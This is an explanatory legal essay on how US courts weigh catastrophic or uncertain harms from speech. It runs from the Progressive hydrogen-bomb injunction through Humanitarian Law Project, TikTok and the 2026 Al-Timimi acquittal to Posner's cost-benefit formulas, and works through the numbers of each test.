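Brennan, joined by Stewart and Thurgood Marshall, thought the Court should not be weighing at all. In his view, the "heavy presumption" against prior restraints described how much the government had to prove within a few narrow exceptions, and judges could not create new exceptions whenever the reasons seemed good. He also gave practical objections to case-by-case weighing. Defense lawyers would routinely ask for these orders to protect themselves, and prosecutors would agree to protect their convictions. Small newspapers couldn't afford to fight the orders, and judges would sometimes be ruling on news about their own competence.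 Judges would also be poor at forecasting whether publicity would taint a jury, since most criminal cases end in a plea bargain and never need one. At Simants's own trial, the court eventually admitted all of the suppressed information as evidence.

White joined Burger's opinion but had "grave doubt" that such an order would ever be justifiable. He wrote that if case after case came out the same way, the Court should announce a general rule to avoid further litigation. It is sensible to weigh individual cases under a formula at first and adopt a rule if the answer never changes, but this works only where there are many similar cases to learn from.

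### Who decides whether there is danger

Two years later the Court considered how far judges could rely on a legislature's view of a danger. In October 1975 a Virginia newspaper had accurately reported that a state commission was investigating a named judge. A court fined the publisher $500 under a Virginia law that made it a crime to reveal the commission's confidential proceedings. The state's highest court admitted that no facts in the record proved a clear and present danger to the courts, but thought no such proof was needed because the legislature had found that danger when it passed the law.

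The U.S. Supreme Court reversed the conviction in *Landmark Communications, Inc. v. Virginia* (1978). Burger, again writing for the Court, questioned whether the danger test was relevant, then explained how to apply it. A judge must independently assess the "imminence and magnitude" of the danger from the particular words, weigh the harm and its likelihood against the need for free expression, and consider whether other measures would work. A legislature's finding can't limit that inquiry, because legislatures would then define the scope of free speech themselves. Sanford had held nearly the opposite in *Gitlow*, and Frankfurter's deference to Congress in *Dennis* would be hard to defend after *Landmark*.

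There was unusually good evidence on whether criminal penalties were necessary. More than 40 states had similar commissions and did not punish outsiders for revealing the commissions' business. Virginia offered little more than "assertion and conjecture" to show that its own commission needed such penalties.

Goodale wrote in *News Media and the Law* that a ruling for Virginia would have let legislatures censor the press just by declaring a publication dangerous. He also noted that the case concerned punishment after publication, not prior restraint. So the weighing of harms still applied to punishment too, at least for truthful reports about the courts. But Burger's version was stricter than Hand's. It made imminence a separate factor again, and Burger followed it with the demanding language of the 1940s contempt cases, under which even a probable danger might not be enough.

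### The Progressive and the hydrogen bomb

In February 1979 the editors of *The Progressive*, a monthly magazine in Wisconsin, sent the Department of Energy a draft article on how a hydrogen bomb works, by the freelance writer Howard Morland, and asked officials to check its accuracy. Morland and the editors wanted to show that government secrecy about nuclear weapons was futile and kept the public out of an important debate. Officials replied that parts of the article contained secret information and offered to help rewrite them. The magazine refused and said it would publish unless a court stopped it.

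The government sued on March 8 under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which authorizes injunctions and forbids anyone to disclose restricted nuclear data with reason to believe that it will be used to injure the United States or to give a foreign nation an advantage. Judge Robert Warren issued a temporary order the next day and a preliminary injunction on March 26. The injunction covered only the technical parts of the article, which was 3,350 words long according to Time's *A judge uses "prior restraint"*.

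Warren (1979) conceded in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* that the article was probably not a do-it-yourself guide, because a country needs a large industry and many skilled scientists to build a hydrogen bomb, and that some of the information was already public. But Hans Bethe, one of the country's leading physicists, had sworn that he did not believe scientists outside the government weapons program knew the concepts in the article. Warren found that it could help a medium-sized nation avoid dead ends and get the bomb sooner. Only five countries had a hydrogen bomb 26 years after the first American explosion, which suggested to him that the missing knowledge was not easy to come by.

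He then compared the two mistakes he might make. Wrongly stopping the article would seriously infringe freedom of the press, while wrongly allowing it "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all." A country can recover from censorship, because people can overthrow dictators and repeal bad laws, but nobody can reverse the loss of life on that scale. This "disparity of risk," as he called it, was one of his main reasons for the injunction.

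Warren did not cite *Dennis* or *Nebraska Press*, but his argument has a close relationship to Hand's formula. Let p be the probability that publication leads to catastrophe, C the cost of wrongly allowing it, and B the cost of wrongly stopping it. If the order would prevent the catastrophe, then issuing it is the better choice when

p × C > (1 − p) × B

which is the same as

p > B ÷ (B + C)

With B at 50 units and C at 100 million, the order is justified if the chance of catastrophe exceeds about one in 2 million. A judge can therefore use the disparity of risk to work out how likely the harm has to be, but the disparity is not evidence that the harm is that likely. Warren did not estimate p.

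He did find a much smaller harm, that the article "could materially reduce" the time some countries needed to build the weapon. From that he concluded that publication "will result in direct, immediate and irreparable damage" by speeding up their programs, and he said this met Stewart's Pentagon Papers test. The acceleration may be nearly immediate, although even that seems doubtful for a project that takes years. Annihilation would require a country to use the article, gain time from it, and then start or provoke a war that would not otherwise have happened. Vinson had made a similar slip in *Dennis*.

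### The case for the order and the case against it

The injunction was more defensible than this suggests. Congress had authorized it, as White had wanted in 1971. It limited debate only modestly, because the magazine could have printed all of its political arguments and most of its article. Warren saw no reason the public needed technical details to discuss nuclear policy. And because the speech was instruction rather than advocacy, Brandeis's remedy of more speech offered little protection.

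The usual alternative to a prior restraint is prosecution after publication, which works mainly by deterrence. The threat of prosecution had not deterred *The Progressive*, and a conviction couldn't have made the information secret again. The preference for later punishment is weakest when the harm is both enormous and irreversible. Brennan had considered a nuclear exception, but for information that "would" start a nuclear holocaust, and Warren had found only that this information "could" help a country develop a hydrogen bomb.

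Warren also tried to avoid ruling. The Federation of American Scientists, whose members included half of America's Nobel laureates, had urged the parties to settle. It warned that other fields, such as genetic engineering, might one day produce methods that were too dangerous to publish but raised questions the public had to debate. Warren offered to appoint a panel of two weapons scientists, two media representatives and a chairman with legal experience to work on the deletions. According to a newspaper report of March 28, 1979, *Judge, in landmark decision, bars article on H-bomb*, the injunction came after a last-minute plea for voluntary censorship failed.

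The first argument against the order is that the editors needed the technical passages as evidence for their claim that an outsider could work out the supposed secret. Without them, readers would have had to take the claim on trust. Warren answered that Morland had needed skill to recognize and combine the right facts, and he mentioned a scientist who had calculated the power of the first atomic explosion from a magazine photograph. But that example also suggests that a government with good physicists could do much of what Morland had done.

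Unlike Burger, Warren did not consider alternatives to an order. He had found that a hydrogen bomb requires a large industry, so the United States could have tried to slow other countries by restricting materials and equipment. In an inquiry like the one in *Nebraska Press*, he would have asked how much the order added to such controls. He also did not ask how soon another writer might repeat Morland's work.

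The government also had an advantage in information, because it held the secrets, classified the evidence and employed many of the people able to judge it. Masur gives this advantage as a second reason, besides people's fear of vivid dangers, that courts overestimate threats from speech. Warren considered appointing independent experts but decided that they would only add to the conflicting opinions. That reason is weak, because most of the experts already in the case had come from one side or the other. Bennett (1980), in *The Broadening Of The Pentagon Papers Standard*, called that broadening an "impermissible misapplication" of the national security exception.

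### How the case ended

Evidence soon emerged against the claim that the concepts were secret. In June 1979 Minnesota Public Radio (1979) recorded the magazine's editor describing a government weapons report that a researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union had found at the Los Alamos library. He said it had been on the public shelves for at least three years and, by the government's own account, contained more secrets than Morland's article. The editor was not neutral, but his claim was specific enough for officials to refute if it was false. Warren heard argument in a closed session on June 12 on whether to reconsider the injunction, and left it in place.

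The magazine appealed and asked for a quick hearing. An appeals court judge refused part of the request, and the court set the case for September 10, 24 weeks after the injunction, according to the Supreme Court order reproduced by Leagle (1979). Burger had written in *Nebraska Press* that a criminal penalty takes full effect only after the appeals are over, while a prior restraint takes effect at once. *The Progressive* therefore could not publish the article while it waited for its hearing.

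In September, a newspaper in Madison printed a letter by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer in California, that contained similar information, and the government moved to dismiss its case. A press report of the time, *H-Bomb Scientists Suspected of Leaks*, quotes the government's lawyers as asking the court to protect their secret filings, some of which they called more sensitive than Morland's article. The lawsuit had therefore led the government to put more dangerous material into court files than it was trying to suppress. Any foreign government could also learn from Bethe's affidavit that Morland was substantially right.

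The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit's *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), dated October 1, consists only of a notice of dismissal. *The Progressive* printed the article in November. Parker (2009), in *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*, says that Warren's opinion continues to provide precedent for decisions about classified information. Lawyers can cite it, but a trial judge's opinion doesn't bind other courts, and no higher court ruled on whether this one was correct.

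The order probably delayed publication by about half a year. The delay may have been useful, since Warren was right that time can matter with weapons of this kind, but it fell far short of the permanent secrecy he assumed in his comparison with annihilation.

### The same weighing, with opposite results

Burger and Warren both weighed a grave harm against a loss of free speech and accepted that prior restraints need an unusually strong justification.

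| | Nebraska Press | The Progressive |
|---|---|---|
| Feared harm | One unfair murder trial | Thermonuclear war |
| Finding on probability | Possible, but not shown with enough certainty | Publication could speed up another country's program; no estimate for war |
| Alternatives | Burger listed them and found no proof that they would fail | Warren proposed a negotiated deletion |
| Would the order work? | Doubtful, because of rumors and publishers elsewhere | Warren assumed that it would |
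| Cost to free speech | Delayed news of a public case | Loss of the technical passages |
| Result | Order struck down | Order issued |

Part of the difference is that Burger examined the probability and Warren mostly didn't. A more careful judge would have asked Burger's questions about the bomb. But it isn't clear that asking them would have freed the magazine under Hand's formula. Suppose there was a 20% chance that some country would save time by using the article, a 1% chance that having the bomb sooner would lead it into a thermonuclear war, and a 10% chance that the war would destroy everyone:

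0.2 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.0002, or 1 in 5,000

If annihilation counts as 100 million units of harm, the expected harm is 20,000 units, compared with 50 for the harm to speech. An order with only a 1% chance of keeping the information from that country would prevent 200 units of expected harm, so it would still be justified under the formula. The magazine could win only by showing that the order would make almost no difference, or by persuading the judge to accept far lower probabilities, which nobody could check.

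Burger's questions protected the press in Nebraska because the harm, though serious, was limited. A judge who treats a harm as practically unlimited can answer them all honestly and still block publication. Brennan's Pentagon Papers rule would have protected *The Progressive* at any of these probabilities, and also a publication that really did have a 10% chance of starting a nuclear war.

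## National security cases after Brandenburg: Humanitarian Law Project, TikTok and Al-Timimi

When the government fears terrorism or espionage, it can often avoid the Brandenburg test by using a law that is not aimed at advocacy, such as one against helping a terrorist group or one restricting who may control an app. Such a law can still burden speech, and judges must decide how certain the government has to be of the harm. The Supreme Court required fairly little certainty in Humanitarian Law Project (2010) and TikTok (2025). In 2026 a federal appeals court required much more in the case of Al-Timimi, who had told a group, some of whom owned rifles, to join a holy war.

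### Teaching law to a terrorist group

Since 1996 federal law has made it a crime to knowingly give "material support or resources" to a group that the Secretary of State has designated a foreign terrorist organization. This support includes money, weapons and safe houses, as well as "training" and, since 2001, "expert advice or assistance."

The Humanitarian Law Project, an American human rights organization, wanted to teach members of the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK) how to use international law to settle disputes peacefully and how to petition the United Nations for relief. The PKK was on the government's list because of its violent campaign for a Kurdish state in Turkey. Several Tamil groups wanted to give similar help to the Liberation Tigers of Tamil Eelam, who had fought for a separate state in Sri Lanka. The organizations sued in 1998 because they feared prosecution. When the litigation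 ended in 2010, the government had charged about 150 people under the law.

In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the plaintiffs first argued that when support consists of speech, prosecutors should have to prove an intent to further terrorism. They would have won under that reading, since they intended the opposite. The Supreme Court had read a similar requirement into the Smith Act's ban on membership in *Scales*, but six justices refused to do so here. Congress had required only that people know about the group's designation or its terrorism, and unlike the Smith Act provision, this law punished giving support rather than being a member.

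The government argued that the law regulated conduct and deserved only intermediate scrutiny. Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for the Supreme Court (2010), disagreed because whether the plaintiffs could speak to the PKK depended on what they said. The law made it a crime to teach a "specific skill" but not to share general knowledge. Roberts applied a "more demanding" standard, without calling it strict scrutiny, and still upheld the law.

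Roberts described several ways in which teaching peaceful skills could lead to violence. Help with a group's lawful work frees its other resources for attacks. It also makes the group look legitimate, which brings in recruits and money. It may offend allies such as Turkey, whose cooperation the United States needs against terrorism. The PKK might use its negotiating skills to buy time and prepare for renewed attacks, a possibility he called "real, not remote." He did not estimate how likely any of these harms were.

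Roberts's evidence was general too. He cited Congress's finding that terrorist groups are so tainted by their crimes that any contribution to them facilitates those crimes, and a State Department official's sworn statement that any material support was "highly likely" to end up benefiting a group's terrorist functions. He supported the idea that the PKK might negotiate in bad faith by citing a book that described how the group had once suspended its fighting and then resumed.

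Roberts credited these predictions because judges don't receive daily intelligence briefings, threats change quickly, and information about secretive groups is hard to get. He wrote that the government's conclusions must often rest on "informed judgment rather than concrete evidence," and that demanding hard proof would be "a dangerous requirement." Because the law was meant to prevent aid that makes attacks more likely, the government did not have to "conclusively link all the pieces in the puzzle." Roberts said the Court was deferring only to the government's facts, not to its reading of the First Amendment, but accepting those facts mostly settles a dispute about whether a harm is likely enough to justify a restriction.

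In Humanitarian Law Project, Roberts referred in passing to the government's efforts to prevent "imminent harms," but the government did not have to show that any attack was near. He did not apply the Brandenburg test because the plaintiffs weren't urging anyone to commit a crime.

Even if Congress was right that every contribution helps terrorism, that shows only that the lessons add something to the danger. Under Hand's formula a judge would also need to know how much, and would have to subtract any good the lessons might do. The opinion gives two figures for the size of the harms: a Tamil Tiger truck bomb that killed 100 people in Colombo in 1996, and more than 22,000 deaths from the PKK's insurgency. Suppose the training had a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to one more attack like Colombo, and a 1 in 100,000 chance of helping to end a war before it killed another 22,000 people:

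- Expected deaths added: 0.001 × 100 = 0.1
- Expected deaths avoided: 0.00001 × 22,000 = 0.22

The probabilities are invented, and slightly different ones would reverse the answer. Roberts complained that the dissent considered only the possible benefits of the training, but he gave those benefits no weight.

### Breyer's dissent

Justice Stephen Breyer, joined by Ruth Bader Ginsburg and Sonia Sotomayor, agreed that keeping resources from terrorists was a compelling interest, but asked how stopping these particular lessons would serve it.

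The government first argued that support is fungible, meaning that one kind can substitute for another. A donation to a PKK clinic clearly lets the group spend its own money on guns, but Breyer did not see how knowing the procedure for a United Nations petition would free up any resources. He pointed out that the State Department's affidavit referred to "funds," "financing" and "goods." Roberts had also suggested that the PKK might petition for money. According to Breyer, the record showed that the plaintiffs meant petitions for recognition under the Geneva Conventions.

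The second answer was that support helps legitimize terrorist groups. Breyer replied that speaking for a group nearly always helps to legitimize it, so this argument has "no natural stopping place." The Court had protected Americans who joined the Communist Party for its lawful aims, although their membership presumably made the Party more respectable. Roberts answered that Congress had chosen a stopping place, because the law covers only support coordinated with a terrorist group or given under its direction. That answer shows where the law stops, but not why the legitimacy argument should stop there too. Breyer thought that independent advocates, whom the law does not cover, probably confer more legitimacy than people working with the group.

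Justice Breyer knew of no earlier case, not even *Schenck* or *Gitlow*, in which the Court had let the government punish teaching because it might give an opponent time to negotiate. He cited *Landmark* for the rule that judges must assess for themselves the danger that speech poses, whatever the legislature has found.

Breyer would have read the law more narrowly. When support consists of speech, the government would have to prove that the defendant intended to help terrorism, or knew that the support was "significantly likely" to help it. "Significantly likely" sets a kind of minimum probability, although he gave no figure. His test does not require the harm to be imminent, so an aviation expert who knowingly advised hijackers could go to prison however far off the hijacking was.

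This seems the better rule. Roberts was right that secretive groups hide their links, and a court that demanded a complete chain of proof would often not get one. But officials who are confident that any support is "highly likely" to benefit terrorism should be able to explain, at least in outline, how teaching a group how to petition would do so.

KPBS's *High Court Backs Material Support Anti-Terror Law* (2010) reports that David Cole, the Georgetown law professor who argued the case for the plaintiffs, said the Court had let Congress turn human-rights advocacy and peacemaking into a terrorist crime. That is true of work done together with a listed group, but anyone acting independently may still praise the PKK or lobby for the Kurds. Roberts denied that the decision would justify a ban on independent speech or the same ban on support for domestic organizations.

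### TikTok and a harm that had not happened

In 2024 Congress passed a law on the video app TikTok, by 352 votes to 65 in the House and 79 to 18 in the Senate. The law barred companies from distributing or maintaining the app in the United States from January 19, 2025, unless its Chinese parent, ByteDance, gave up control. TikTok had more than 170 million American users. The government did not dispute that a sale within the 270 days allowed was commercially infeasible, so in practice the law was a ban.

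Officials feared that China would use the app to collect Americans' personal data and to secretly change what users saw. In *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld the law without dissent, relying only on the concern about data collection. It issued the unsigned opinion a week after oral argument.

The Court was not sure that the First Amendment applied to a law regulating who controls a company, so it assumed that it did without deciding the question. Sotomayor thought that precedent left no doubt that it applied, since TikTok selects and arranges videos and the law stopped it from distributing them.

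After assuming that the First Amendment applied, the Court chose intermediate scrutiny because the worry about data had nothing to do with what anyone said on TikTok, and the company could not escape the law by changing its videos. Justice Neil Gorsuch had serious doubts about using intermediate scrutiny but thought the government's interest was compelling in any case. The appeals court had also upheld the law, assuming that strict scrutiny applied.

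TikTok did not seriously dispute how much data it collected or what a spy could do with it. It argued that China was "unlikely" to demand the data because it had better ways to get such information. The Court deferred to Congress on this question of probability, saying that judges must give substantial weight to Congress's predictions. ByteDance was subject to Chinese laws that could force it to hand over data, and China had spent years building large collections of data on Americans. Even if China had not yet used ByteDance for this, the Court reasoned, the conclusion that it "might do so" was a reasonable inference from substantial evidence. The Court then quoted the phrase "informed judgment" from *Humanitarian Law Project*.

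The standard of "reasonable inference" and "substantial evidence" concerns how well the record supports a conclusion, not how probable the harm must be. A forecaster can have excellent evidence that the chance of a hurricane is 5%. If the government only has to show that China might act, good evidence of a small chance is enough, and the Court did not say how small a chance would be too small.

The Court also asked little of the government on alternatives to the law. TikTok proposed disclosure rules, limits on data sharing, and a security agreement that the executive branch had spent two years negotiating and then judged inadequate. The Court said that under intermediate scrutiny, a law can stand even if a less restrictive one would work adequately. In *Nebraska Press*, by contrast, Burger had struck down an order partly because nobody had shown that the alternatives would fail. Gorsuch looked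 at the alternatives more closely, and noted that warning TikTok's users would not protect other people whose details were in those users' contact lists.

Deference was still easier to justify in *TikTok* than in *Humanitarian Law Project*. China had the legal power to obtain the data and a record of collecting similar data, whereas Roberts had to speculate about most of the steps between legal training and a bombing. The harm also did not depend on persuading anyone, so counter-speech could not prevent it. The justices refused to consider classified evidence that the government had withheld from TikTok's lawyers, which put the company in a better position than *The Progressive* had been. But the law also burdened a vast number of people who had done nothing wrong. The justices stressed that their holding was narrow and said a law aimed at any other speaker would need a separate inquiry.

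Gorsuch acknowledged that predicting a foreign adversary's conduct requires "large elements of prophecy," a phrase Justice Jackson used in 1948. Three years later, in *Dennis*, the same doubt about predicting danger led Jackson to excuse the government from proving any. The justices in 2025 still wanted some evidence, which is an improvement on Jackson's approach.

### Ali Al-Timimi and "quite soon"

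The third case, *United States of America v. Ali Al-Timimi*, was a prosecution for advocacy, and this time the government lost. Judge Wynn (2026) wrote for a unanimous panel of the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Virginia.

Al-Timimi lectured at an Islamic center in Falls Church, Virginia. Some young men who came to know him there had been preparing since at least 2000 to fight abroad. They practiced by playing paintball, and several bought AK-47s or similar rifles. Al-Timimi didn't take part, but when the FBI started asking about the paintball, he advised them to be more discreet.

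On September 16, 2001, five days after the attacks, Al-Timimi spoke to a group of these men at the home of one of them, Yong Kwon. He first had Kwon turn off the phones. According to Kwon's testimony, he told them to repent, leave the United States and "join the mujahideen," and said that fighting the Indians, the Russians or the Americans was legitimate jihad. He encouraged them to train with Lashkar-e-Taiba, a militant group in Pakistan, and to arrange this through a man in the room who had been to one of its camps. Kwon and another man, Mahmood Hasan, applied for visas the next day. Over lunch on September 19, Al-Timimi told them to carry nothing suspicious and, if the authorities stopped them at the airport, to act scared and ask for their lawyers and their mothers.

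Several of the men reached the camps and trained with weapons, including rocket-propelled grenades. None fought, because Lashkar-e-Taiba stopped sending people to Afghanistan.

A jury convicted Al-Timimi on ten counts, among them soliciting others to wage war against the United States. In July 2005 the trial judge sentenced him to life in prison on one firearms count and added consecutive terms totaling 60 years on three other counts. He appealed, but later that year news reports revealed secret government surveillance programs, and the appeals court sent the case back so that his lawyers could look for undisclosed evidence. The trial judge did not finish ruling on their requests until May 2014. Al-Timimi appealed again and found more documents, and the appeals court sent the case back a second time. Meanwhile the Supreme Court struck down as too vague the definition of a violent crime on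 which three of his convictions rested. The trial judge vacated those three in July 2024, including the one that carried the life sentence. Al-Timimi had been confined to his home since his release from prison in 2020.

On January 9, 2026, the Fourth Circuit ordered Al-Timimi's acquittal on the remaining seven counts. The judges examined the evidence for themselves, as the Supreme Court requires in free speech cases. Judge Wynn restated the Brandenburg test more plainly, writing that the speaker must both intend and be likely to produce lawless action "quite soon" and in a definite way.

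Wynn said there was no formula for how soon a crime must follow speech to count as imminent. He relied on *United States v. Fullmer* (2009), in which the Third Circuit had held that a gap of three weeks between speech and crime was too long. That is hard to reconcile with *Rubin*, where a California court had accepted a gap of five weeks. To explain the reason for the rule, Wynn turned to Holmes's dissent in *Abrams*, which would have let the government act only in an emergency.

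Definiteness comes from the phrase "indefinite future time" in *Hess*, and Wynn made it a separate requirement. In *Fullmer*, an animal-rights campaign met it by emailing supporters to join an online attack on a company at a specified time, linking to the tools they would need, and posting updates during the attack. The First Amendment did not protect those communications, but it did protect a list of "Top Twenty Terror Tactics" that the campaign had put on the same website without any plan to use them.

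Al-Timimi had not set a date or named a camp, and he had offered three possible enemies. The court concluded that, at most, he had encouraged a general kind of crime "at some point in the near future."

The ruling is harder to justify because his listeners acted quickly. Two days before the meeting, Kwon had paid his rent because he had no plans to travel. Right afterwards he ordered coats suitable for the camps, and he testified that the talk was a big factor in his decision. This is far better evidence of likelihood than the government had in *Dennis*, where it could not point to one person whom the defendants' teaching had moved to act. The ruling makes sense only because the test also depends on what the speaker urged and when the crime was to happen. Applying for a visa is not a crime, and friends, family or the police had time to intervene between the application and any fighting.

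Wynn quoted the *Noto* sentence about "steeling" a group for violence and accepted that a state may punish speech that does this, but he did not say whether Al-Timimi had done so. The men seem to fit the description, since they already had rifles and combat training and left the meeting "fired up." The result of the case suggests that prosecutors must prove imminence and definiteness even when a speaker has steeled a group, but a later court could disagree.

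### Helping with a crime

Most of the charges against Al-Timimi were for aiding and abetting, which falls under a different rule. The Fourth Circuit had explained that rule in *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), in which relatives of three murder victims sued the publisher of *Hit Man*, a manual for contract killers whose instructions the murderer had followed. For the purposes of its motion, the publisher conceded that it had intended criminals to use the book. The court let the case go to trial, holding that imminence matters only when the government tries to restrict "advocacy, as such." Someone who explains how to commit a crime, intending that the reader commit it, is liable for assisting the crime rather than for expressing an opinion.

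This fits Brandeis's reason for requiring imminence, since time to answer is little use against a set of instructions.

In *United States v. Hansen* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld a federal law against encouraging or inducing illegal immigration by reading it to cover only solicitation and facilitation. The Court defined solicitation as intentionally encouraging an unlawful act, and the crime is complete once the encouragement occurs. It defined facilitation, or aiding and abetting, as assisting a wrongdoer with intent to further an offense, and this is punishable only if someone commits the offense. Words alone may be enough for either crime, but both require an intent to bring about "a particular unlawful act."

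Intent therefore limits aiding-and-abetting liability as imminence limits liability for advocacy, and the gravity of the crime does not matter. In *United States v. Kelley* (1985), the Fourth Circuit had upheld a conviction for helping people file false tax forms, since the defendant had supplied the forms and explained how to fill them in. A court in an aiding-and-abetting case also does not have to predict anything, because the crime has already happened. Jackson thought judges could manage this kind of judgment about past events.

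Courts have sometimes mixed the rules. *Rubin* and some other state decisions merged incitement with solicitation, and *Kelley* itself borrowed language from *Brandenburg*. Wynn applied the rules separately and held that Al-Timimi had encouraged crimes but had not assisted any or solicited a particular one. Omar Abdel Rahman, by contrast, had told a follower to shoot President Hosni Mubarak of Egypt during a planned visit to the United States.

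The court's reasoning is weakest on the conversation over lunch. Al-Timimi told two men on their way to a militant camp how to get through an airport. That is assistance in any ordinary sense, and it concerned a specific trip, yet the court called it general advice. Lack of intent would have been a better ground for acquittal. The charges included inducing the men to carry rocket-propelled grenades, and it is hard to find evidence that Al-Timimi had that crime in mind when he told them to ask for their mothers.

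Facilitation law also has a gap, because a person who publishes dangerous instructions without wanting anyone to commit a crime, as *The Progressive* did, is neither inciting nor aiding one. Eugene Volokh, a First Amendment scholar, has proposed an exception to constitutional protection for some speech of this kind.

### Criticism of the Al-Timimi ruling

An article in City Journal, a magazine of the Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank, called Al-Timimi the ringleader of a terrorist cell. It argued that the court had no real standard for how specific a call to crime must be, so judges were relying on intuition, and that a jury should decide the question. The jury in this case had already decided it. The article added that solicitation will be extremely hard to prove if telling men known to be armed to attack America is too vague.

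The complaint about vagueness is partly fair, since "quite soon" and "definite" are not precise. But a judge can look for a date, a target and a method in a transcript, and Al-Timimi's words contained at best part of a method. The argument for juries is weaker, because juries readily convicted critics of the First World War. The ruling did not prevent the government from prosecuting the listeners. A grand jury indicted eleven men connected with the center in 2003, though only after some of them had trained in Pakistan.

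City Journal also contrasted the ruling with *Humanitarian Law Project*, where the justices deferred to Congress and the President on speech that helps terrorists. That comparison overlooks the fact that Roberts upheld only a ban on support coordinated with a listed terrorist group, and refused to endorse any restriction on independent speech.

The article predicted that the Supreme Court would probably not review the case. The Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts, listed the ruling among notable opinions in January 2026. Its entries through late May include no later decision in the case, although the list might well omit an order refusing review.

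### The cases compared

| Case | Type of speech | Proof demanded | Must the harm be imminent? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Humanitarian Law Project* | Lessons in law for a listed terrorist group | Officials' informed judgment that any support helps terrorism | No | Law upheld |
| *TikTok* | Videos on an app under Chinese control | A reasonable inference that China might take users' data | No | Law upheld |
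| *Al-Timimi* | Urging men to join foreign fighters | Intent, and the likelihood of a definite crime | Yes, "quite soon" | Acquittal |
| *Rice* | Instructions for murder | Intent, and help with a murder that took place | No | Suit against the publisher could proceed |
| *Hansen* | Encouraging illegal immigration | Intent to bring about a particular crime | No | Law upheld on a narrow reading |

The gravity of the feared harm explains very little of this. Lashkar-e-Taiba was not on the State Department's list of foreign terrorist organizations when Al-Timimi spoke, and was added that December. If he had given the same talk a year later under the group's direction, prosecutors could probably have convicted him of giving material support without showing that any attack was near or even likely. If he had acted on his own, *Brandenburg* would still have protected him. Recruiting under a group's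 direction is more dangerous because the group is ready to receive the recruits, but that is a reason to think the harm is more likely, which is the kind of thing Breyer would have made the government prove.

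## Proposals for weighing catastrophic but unlikely harms from speech

The cases mostly leave open what a court should do about speech that creates a very small chance of an enormous harm. Hand's formula often allows the government to restrict such speech, but the Brandenburg test does not, at least when the speech is advocacy. For other kinds of speech, judges have largely improvised. Several legal scholars have proposed rules, but they disagree about whether a judge should multiply probability by gravity at all, and about how unlikely a disaster must be before a court may ignore it.

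### Posner's revision of Hand's formula

Richard Posner, a federal appeals judge and a founder of the economic analysis of law, kept the multiplication and changed the terms around it. In *Free Speech in an Economic Perspective* (1986) he proposed that courts uphold a restriction when

V + E < P × L ÷ (1 + i)ⁿ

P is the probability of the harm, L is its size, n is the number of years until it occurs, and i is the discount rate, the percentage by which each year of delay reduces the weight given to a harm. On the other side, V is the value of the speech that the restriction suppresses, as Hammer (1988) explains in *Free Speech and the "Acid Bath"*. E is the cost of legal error, which arises because even well-meant rules restrict speech they were not aimed at and because judges may favor the existing political order. V and E together replace Hand's B.

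Posner also told judges which factors should affect their estimates of V and P. V is higher when the speech has a large audience, or when a law singles out one viewpoint. P is higher when the speaker intends the harm, stirs emotions or appeals to the listeners' self-interest, and lower in an educated country with stable institutions. Hammer objects that this comes close to denying protection to speech because it is effective. The civil rights leaders of the 1950s and 1960s made emotional calls for immediate action to audiences with a great deal to gain, at a time when many people feared unrest.

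The discount rate is the clearest break with Hand, who thought it irrational to count a harm for less because it is twenty years away. Take a 10% chance of a harm of 1,000 units in twenty years, and a restriction that costs 50 units in all. Hand would compare 50 with 100 and restrict the speech. Posner would first shrink the 100:

- At 3% a year: 100 ÷ 1.03²⁰ ≈ 55 units, so restrict.
- At 4% a year: 100 ÷ 1.04²⁰ ≈ 46 units, so protect.
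- At 7% a year: 100 ÷ 1.07²⁰ ≈ 26 units, so protect.

A difference of one percentage point in the discount rate decides the case, and nothing about the speaker, the audience or the danger helps a judge choose the rate. Economists discount future money because people prefer to have things sooner and can invest what they have in the meantime. Neither reason explains why a person killed in twenty years should matter half as much as a person killed today. LawAI, a legal research institute, has urged federal agencies to use a discount rate of zero for irreversible effects when they weigh the costs and benefits of regulations.

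Discounting L for delay counts the delay twice, because P already falls when there is time for counterargument and other remedies. This undercuts Posner's best defence of the discount, which would be that delay gives people time to prevent the harm. A harm can also be delayed without being uncertain. In *"Clear and Present Danger" and Criminal Speech*, Greenawalt gives the example of teenagers who start smoking. Serious illness is decades away for them, yet doctors know that a significant proportion will suffer it.

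Discounting also does very little when the harm is enormous. If the gravity in the example rises from 1,000 units to 1 million, the expected harm is 100,000 units. At 4% a year, the harm would have to be about 194 years away for the discounted figure to fall to 50. A discount rate therefore gives speakers little protection against forecasts of catastrophe, though it does protect them against forecasts of moderate harm.

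The error term, E, has a similar limit. Hammer thinks that giving E serious weight would lead to broad protection for all kinds of speech, which is plausible for ordinary harms. If a judge puts the chance of harm at 10% when it is really 1%, and the gravity is 1,000, the judge overstates the expected harm by 90 units, and an E of 90 cancels the mistake. With a gravity of 1 million, the judge overstates it by 90,000. To cancel such mistakes, E would have to grow with the size of the feared harm, but the costs Posner put into it depend mostly on how much speech officials wrongly suppress.

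### Posner's later versions

Posner's chapter in *Eternally Vigilant* (2002), the book that also contains Greenawalt's, has a longer formula. The government may ban speech if

pH ÷ (1 + d)ⁿ + O ≥ B + A

Here H is the harm, d the discount rate, O the offence the speech causes, B the benefit of the speech and A the cost of administering the ban. Posner went on to argue for leaving offence out of free speech cases, so his more useful change was to also ask how strict a restriction should be.

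Hammer had pointed out that the 1986 formula could approve a broad ban even when a narrow one worked better. Hand had guarded against this with the words "as is necessary to avoid the danger," but Posner's inequality had no equivalent. Suppose that, out of 100 units of expected harm from speech, a narrow ban prevents 70 and imposes a burden of 20, while a broad ban prevents 90 and imposes a burden of 60. The broad ban passes a simple test, since 60 is less than 90. But compared with the narrow ban, it adds 40 units of burden and prevents only 20 more units of harm. Under the 2002 version, the government should stop tightening the rule when "one more turn of the strictness screw" would add more burden than it prevents in harm, so here it should choose the narrow ban.

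Posner called the formulas a heuristic and did not expect judges to calculate with them. He admitted that "we just don't know a great deal" about the social effects of free speech, and thought courts generally could not measure the benefits of speech. He also wanted the government to bear the burden of showing, with some confidence, that a restriction's benefits exceed its costs. Hand's formula had left open who bears that burden.

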